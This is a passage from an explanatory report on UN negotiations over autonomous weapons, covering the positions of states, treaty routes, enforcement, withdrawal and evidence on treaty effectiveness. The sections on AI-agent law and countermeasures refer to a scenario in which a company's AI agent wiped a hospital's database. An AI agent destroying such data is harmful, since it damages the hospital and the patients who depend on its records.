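The change of verb matters because governments normally negotiate when they intend to conclude an agreement, whereas experts can elaborate a text that never becomes one. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. A diplomat from a country that supported new rules told Reuters that the result could have been much worse.

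The procedural disputes also prevented a review of how states were applying the convention's existing rules. Anews reports that the conference did not carry one out, although civilian casualties were rising.

### Who stood where

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

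Russia and the United States resisted binding rules, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had done so too. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. Switzerland was aiming for a binding text but had said in September that it could accept a mixture.

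China says it favours a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde considers this position deliberately ambiguous. In September India's delegate wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

The General Assembly votes have changed little. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* records 161 votes for the committee's 2024 resolution, three against and 13 abstentions. The campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the committee's 2025 vote as 156 to five, with eight abstentions. The United States voted for the first such resolution, in 2023, but has since moved into opposition. Voting for negotiations also does not commit a state to join any resulting treaty. Ukraine, for instance, would have to accept limits if it joined during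 a war in which it relies heavily on drones.

### The argument over existing law

Russia and the United States have a better case than their tactics suggest. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Russia's delegate argued in September that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does, which is plausible in some cases. Unlike an artillery shell, a drone that recognises an ambulance can break off its attack. A limit on flight time could therefore prohibit a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the shells an army would fire instead.

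Treaties are also hard to amend, and under the CCW's procedures every party would have to accept a correction. The American delegate proposed that the experts keep clarifying how existing rules apply, with subgroups on technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such guidance is easier to update as weapons change.

Defence ministries probably find the argument about rivals the most persuasive. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called it a "prisoner's dilemma". Suppose two neighbours promise not to build weapons that attack without human approval, and both would be safer if neither had them. Each can gain an advantage by cheating if it expects the other to keep its promise, and needs the weapons to keep up if it expects the other to cheat. Both therefore build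 them and end up less safe.

The states that want new law dispute the practical claims and add a moral one. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds said programming should not determine who lives and dies, and that better technology cannot change this. If Hinds is right, a drone that chooses its own human targets is unacceptable even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute is more concerned that criminals and armed groups could also acquire the weapons, because they are easy to buy or build, unlike nuclear weapons.

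A treaty on autonomous weapons would do less about present wars than campaigners sometimes claim. KPBS reports a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but also says humans remain in control for now, so the treaty's rules would not cover most of those drones.

The American delegate told the September meeting that the group needed more time to work out how IHL applies to these weapons and when armies should review modified ones. So both sides accept that some questions are unanswered, but they disagree about whether the answers should be binding. Binding answers would give other states a legal claim after a breach, and they would normally go through national parliaments before taking effect.

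A treaty can change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma if its parties can detect cheating and respond to it. The dilemma is therefore a strong argument only against treaties whose parties cannot do this. But some of the governments that distrust their rivals, such as Russia, also oppose checks as modest as internal investigations.

### Routes around consensus

States that want a treaty do not have to wait until 2028. Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views and must convene a conference open to all states if at least 65 of the 128 parties agree. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if the review conference failed. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate by September would meet the threshold on paper.

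But supporting negotiations in a speech is easier than signing a letter that would start them over Russia's objections. A majority can start the process, but Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could attend the conference and argue that this gives it a veto over the protocol.

Negotiating a separate treaty prevents opposed states from blocking it, though they can still refuse to join. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them, and many governments considered the result inadequate. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Willing states negotiated the treaty under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if they could not agree, and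 122 of them signed it in December 1997. Governments followed a similar course with cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. In March 2026 the expert group's chair acknowledged that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

The General Assembly is the other forum that can act by majority. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to three. The 2026 elements could follow the same path, but negotiators would first have to turn them into treaty clauses and would probably want to restore some of what they lost in September.

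| Route | Who can block it | Precedent | What the main producers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol by consensus | Any party | Blinding lasers, 1995 | The United States, Russia and China joined |
| Conference under Article 8 of the CCW | A majority can refuse to hold it, and one state may be able to block the result | None for a new weapon | Unknown |
| Separate treaty among willing states | Nobody outside the process | Landmines, 1997, and cluster munitions, 2008 | The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out |
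| General Assembly vote | A majority | Arms trade, 2013, and nuclear weapons, 2017 | China joined the arms trade treaty in 2020, the United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia stayed out. No nuclear-armed state joined the nuclear ban |

The absence of producer countries would do more harm to a treaty on autonomous weapons than it did to the landmine treaty. A country that renounces landmines loses one way of defending a border, but a country that renounces weapons that select their own targets may lose battles against an army that still uses them, particularly where jamming cuts the link between pilots and drones. Trade controls would also have gaps, because a treaty without the United States could not restrict US exports of parts like the American-made Nvidia computer that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drone.

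A separate treaty could set a detailed standard, and other states could join later, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty. It could also include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which has little chance of being adopted by consensus. The choice is between a weak text that Russia and the United States accept and a stronger one that would at first bind mainly states unlikely to break it. If the experts have made no progress on legal form by the end of 2027, waiting will be hard to defend.

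Non-binding agreements among willing states have also lost support. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in February 2026, signed its successor, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. Hiebert wants middle-sized powers to write a code of conduct anyway and preserve it until the larger ones see its value.

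### What binds states on AI agents

Even fewer binding laws deal specifically with AI agents. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Israel, Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty requires governments to assess AI's risks to human rights and provide remedies for violations. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, ratify it.

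Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* describes the treaty's main gaps. The treaty covers public bodies and companies acting for them, but lets each state decide how far to apply the rules to other companies. It exempts activities that protect national security if they comply with international law. It has no sanctions, relies on states to report on themselves, and lets them withdraw after giving notice.

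The treaty would therefore do little for the hospital. The company whose agent wiped the database was not acting for the government, so its duties would depend on what its home state had chosen to apply. If an intelligence service had sent the agent, that service's government would invoke the national security exemption. The hospital's government could reply that the operation violated international law and so fell outside the exemption, but it would first have to win that argument under the older rules.

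Newer initiatives on AI risk are not binding. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet that deadline. The 2026 deadline Guterres set for a treaty on autonomous weapons is about to pass.

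### Deterring a state that breaks its promise

Whether a binding treaty deters a state from breaching it depends on the gain from cheating (*G*), the chance of detection (*p*) and the penalty other states impose if they detect it (*S*). Cheating is worthwhile if *G* is larger than *p* × *S*. In the earlier example of random checks on sealed records, inspectors had about a 63% chance of catching the cheat, so the penalty would have to be at least 1.6 times the gain. Examining three times as many records raised the chance to 95%, which lowered the required penalty to about 1.05 times the gain. If the penalty is close to zero, better inspections make almost no difference.

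The CCW has no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. Parties with a complaint can consult each other and raise it at meetings, which decide by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stronger because it has a permanent organisation with inspectors, and its member states can make decisions by vote. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify perpetrators, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. A treaty on autonomous weapons could give its members the same powers, but it would have to do so from the beginning, because the states most likely to face an investigation would oppose adding them later.

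### Courts and the Security Council

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. States can do this for a particular dispute, in general, or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the court. Bosnia could sue Serbia because the Genocide Convention contains such a clause, which the CCW lacks. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the court's jurisdiction in general, and it does so with exceptions. A state whose bus was hit by an American, Russian or Chinese drone would therefore usually need the other government's agreement to bring a case.

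States can also disregard rulings of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction before the court ruled in favour of Nicaragua in 1986. It then rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them.

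The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Three of the five, the United States, Russia and China, are leading developers of autonomous weapons. The Council can therefore act against a small state that breaks the treaty if no permanent member objects, but not against any of those three or an ally that one of them protects.

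The International Criminal Court tries individuals. It generally has jurisdiction if the accused is a citizen of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined, but the court can still try a Russian officer for a war crime in Ukraine. In March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The court has no police of its own, and when Putin visited Mongolia, a member, in September 2024, the Mongolian authorities did not arrest him.

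Breaching a new weapons treaty would not automatically be a crime that the International Criminal Court can try. The Rome Statute's list of crimes includes deliberate attacks on civilians, but not sending out a drone for five hours when a treaty's limit is three. Members added the use of blinding lasers to the list in 2017, 22 years after the protocol banning them was adopted, and the amendment applies only to members that accept it.

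### Countermeasures

An injured state can also respond on its own. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles allow countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop a breach or repair the harm. For example, the hospital's government could suspend an agreement that gives companies from the other state access to its market. The injured state must normally ask the other state to comply first, keep its response proportionate to the injury, and end the response when the other state complies. It may not use force or violate basic human rights.

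Countermeasures are better suited to violations involving AI agents than to those involving weapons. The hospital's government and the company's home state probably trade with each other, so each has something to lose. Two states at war have usually stopped cooperating already, so they have little left to suspend. Pressure would then have to come from other countries, but the 2001 articles leave open whether states that are not themselves injured may take countermeasures. Governments often do so anyway. For example, Western countries have frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves since 2022.

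Governments can also take unfriendly steps that break no rule, such as refusing visas or cutting off voluntary aid. In July 2020 the EU sanctioned a Russian military intelligence unit for NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. The sanctions did not end Russian cyber operations, but they showed that states can impose some penalty without a court, provided they are confident about who was responsible.

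Retaliating in kind is the most obvious way to punish a breach in war, and the most dangerous. If one army starts using drones that hunt people, its enemy will want to do the same. The law of treaties normally lets a state suspend a treaty after another party seriously breaches it, but not the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. Many states that joined the 1925 ban on chemical weapons reserved the right to retaliate with them, and fear of retaliation probably did more than the ban to keep gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow retaliation against military equipment while keeping the rules that protect people binding even after a breach.

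### Leaving the treaty

A state can also avoid a breach by withdrawing first. Five European members of the landmine treaty did so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made them fear for their own borders. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the UN:

| Country | Notification | End of its obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
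| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Russia never joined that treaty or the landmine treaty, and it has laid landmines across large parts of Ukraine. In a war with Russia, each of the five countries would therefore have been the only side that had renounced landmines.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the landmine treaty, a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected. The clause was meant to keep states bound during a war, but it may have led Ukraine to ignore the exit rules altogether. The CCW has a similar clause, with a one-year notice period, that would apply to any CCW protocol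 on autonomous weapons.

The mine ban treaty failed to keep five of its members when they felt threatened, but none of them laid mines secretly while still a member, and each government had to defend its decision in parliament and wait six months. A state would be much more likely to cheat secretly on limits on autonomy, because an army can change software overnight. An autonomous weapons treaty could make withdrawal less attractive by lengthening the notice period, or by allowing members to use certain weapons against an enemy that has not joined. The second option would weaken the treaty from the start, but it might persuade a country like Finland to stay.

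### Whether treaties work without enforcement

In 2022 the health law scholar Steven Hoffman and co-authors published a review in the journal PNAS titled *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not, and enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make them more effective.

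This is serious evidence against a treaty without penalties, but the evidence has limits. Nobody can assign treaties to countries at random, so the studies mostly compare states that joined with those that did not, or the same states before and after joining. States that join may already have been planning to do what the treaty requires, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the related point in 1996 that high compliance may only mean that a treaty required little.

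Comparing members with non-members can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. If the treaty contributed to that restraint, the comparison would miss the effect, because both groups changed. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) found that the landmine treaty also influenced states that had rejected it. There are also far fewer statistical studies of weapons bans than of trade agreements or human rights treaties, so the average is an uncertain guide to how a ban on one kind of weapon would work.

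Some weapons bans have held, but several collapsed when the weapon turned out to be useful. States promised in 1899 not to use projectiles that spread poisonous gas, and both sides were using gas by 1915. In 1936 the main naval powers, including the United States, agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first bringing their crews to safety. Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare.

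The ban on blinding lasers is the main counterexample. The CCW's parties adopted it by consensus in October 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. It has no inspections or penalties, yet since then no army is known to have used a laser designed to blind people in war. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners cite it as proof that states can ban a weapon in advance.

Crootof, who proposed war torts, argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers was a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies did not need blinding lasers, because they had many other ways to disable a soldier. The ban is also narrow, covering lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but not range-finders or lasers that only dazzle. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in a 2022 study of past attempts at arms control, similarly found that success depends partly on whether a weapon seems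 more horrible than useful, and on whether states can draw a clear line and verify compliance.

Autonomous weapons as a whole do badly on these tests because they are useful, their definition is disputed, and software is hard to inspect. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do somewhat better because it is narrower, the idea of a machine hunting people already disturbs the public, and armies could keep their anti-tank and anti-radar weapons. But drones that hunt infantry are far more useful to armies than blinding lasers were, so the two cases are only partly alike.

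### Stigma, procurement and national law

Defenders of treaties reply that punishment by other states is only one way a treaty affects behaviour. Some of Hoffman and co-authors' results support them, since the treaties that worked seemed to do so early, through social pressure and changing norms rather than slower legal processes.

A treaty can stigmatize a weapon and make it harder to sell. The American company Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. Textron had relied on foreign buyers, and the political climate had made it hard to get export approval. Banks and pension funds in several countries had also stopped investing in cluster bomb producers. Similar pressure could affect autonomous weapons makers that depend on civilian investors and customers, as large AI companies do, but it would have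 less effect on a state-owned arms factory in Russia.

Stigma can also fade in war. In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions, and in November 2024 it approved sending anti-personnel mines. Ukraine had joined the landmine treaty but not the cluster munitions treaty.

National law is more reliable than international enforcement where courts are independent. The landmine treaty obliges its members to punish violations by people under their jurisdiction, and Britain's Landmines Act of 1998 made it a crime to produce, possess or transfer the mines. A prosecutor can enforce such a law without permission from the ICJ or the Security Council. The law also affects a company's decisions long before a weapon is used, because lawyers check contracts and managers could go to prison. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require every party to make it a crime to sell a system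 that attacks people without a human decision.

Trade restrictions could help enforce rules on AI agents, an option that weapons negotiators lack because armies, unlike AI companies, don't earn money abroad. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred its parties from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments outside the treaty had a reason to join, since their producers would otherwise lose customers, and eventually every UN member did. An agreement on agents could similarly close its parties' markets to developers from countries without an incident-reporting law or a regulator that warns foreign governments. This would work only if developers could not afford to lose those markets. The EU can already restrict access to its market under the AI Act.
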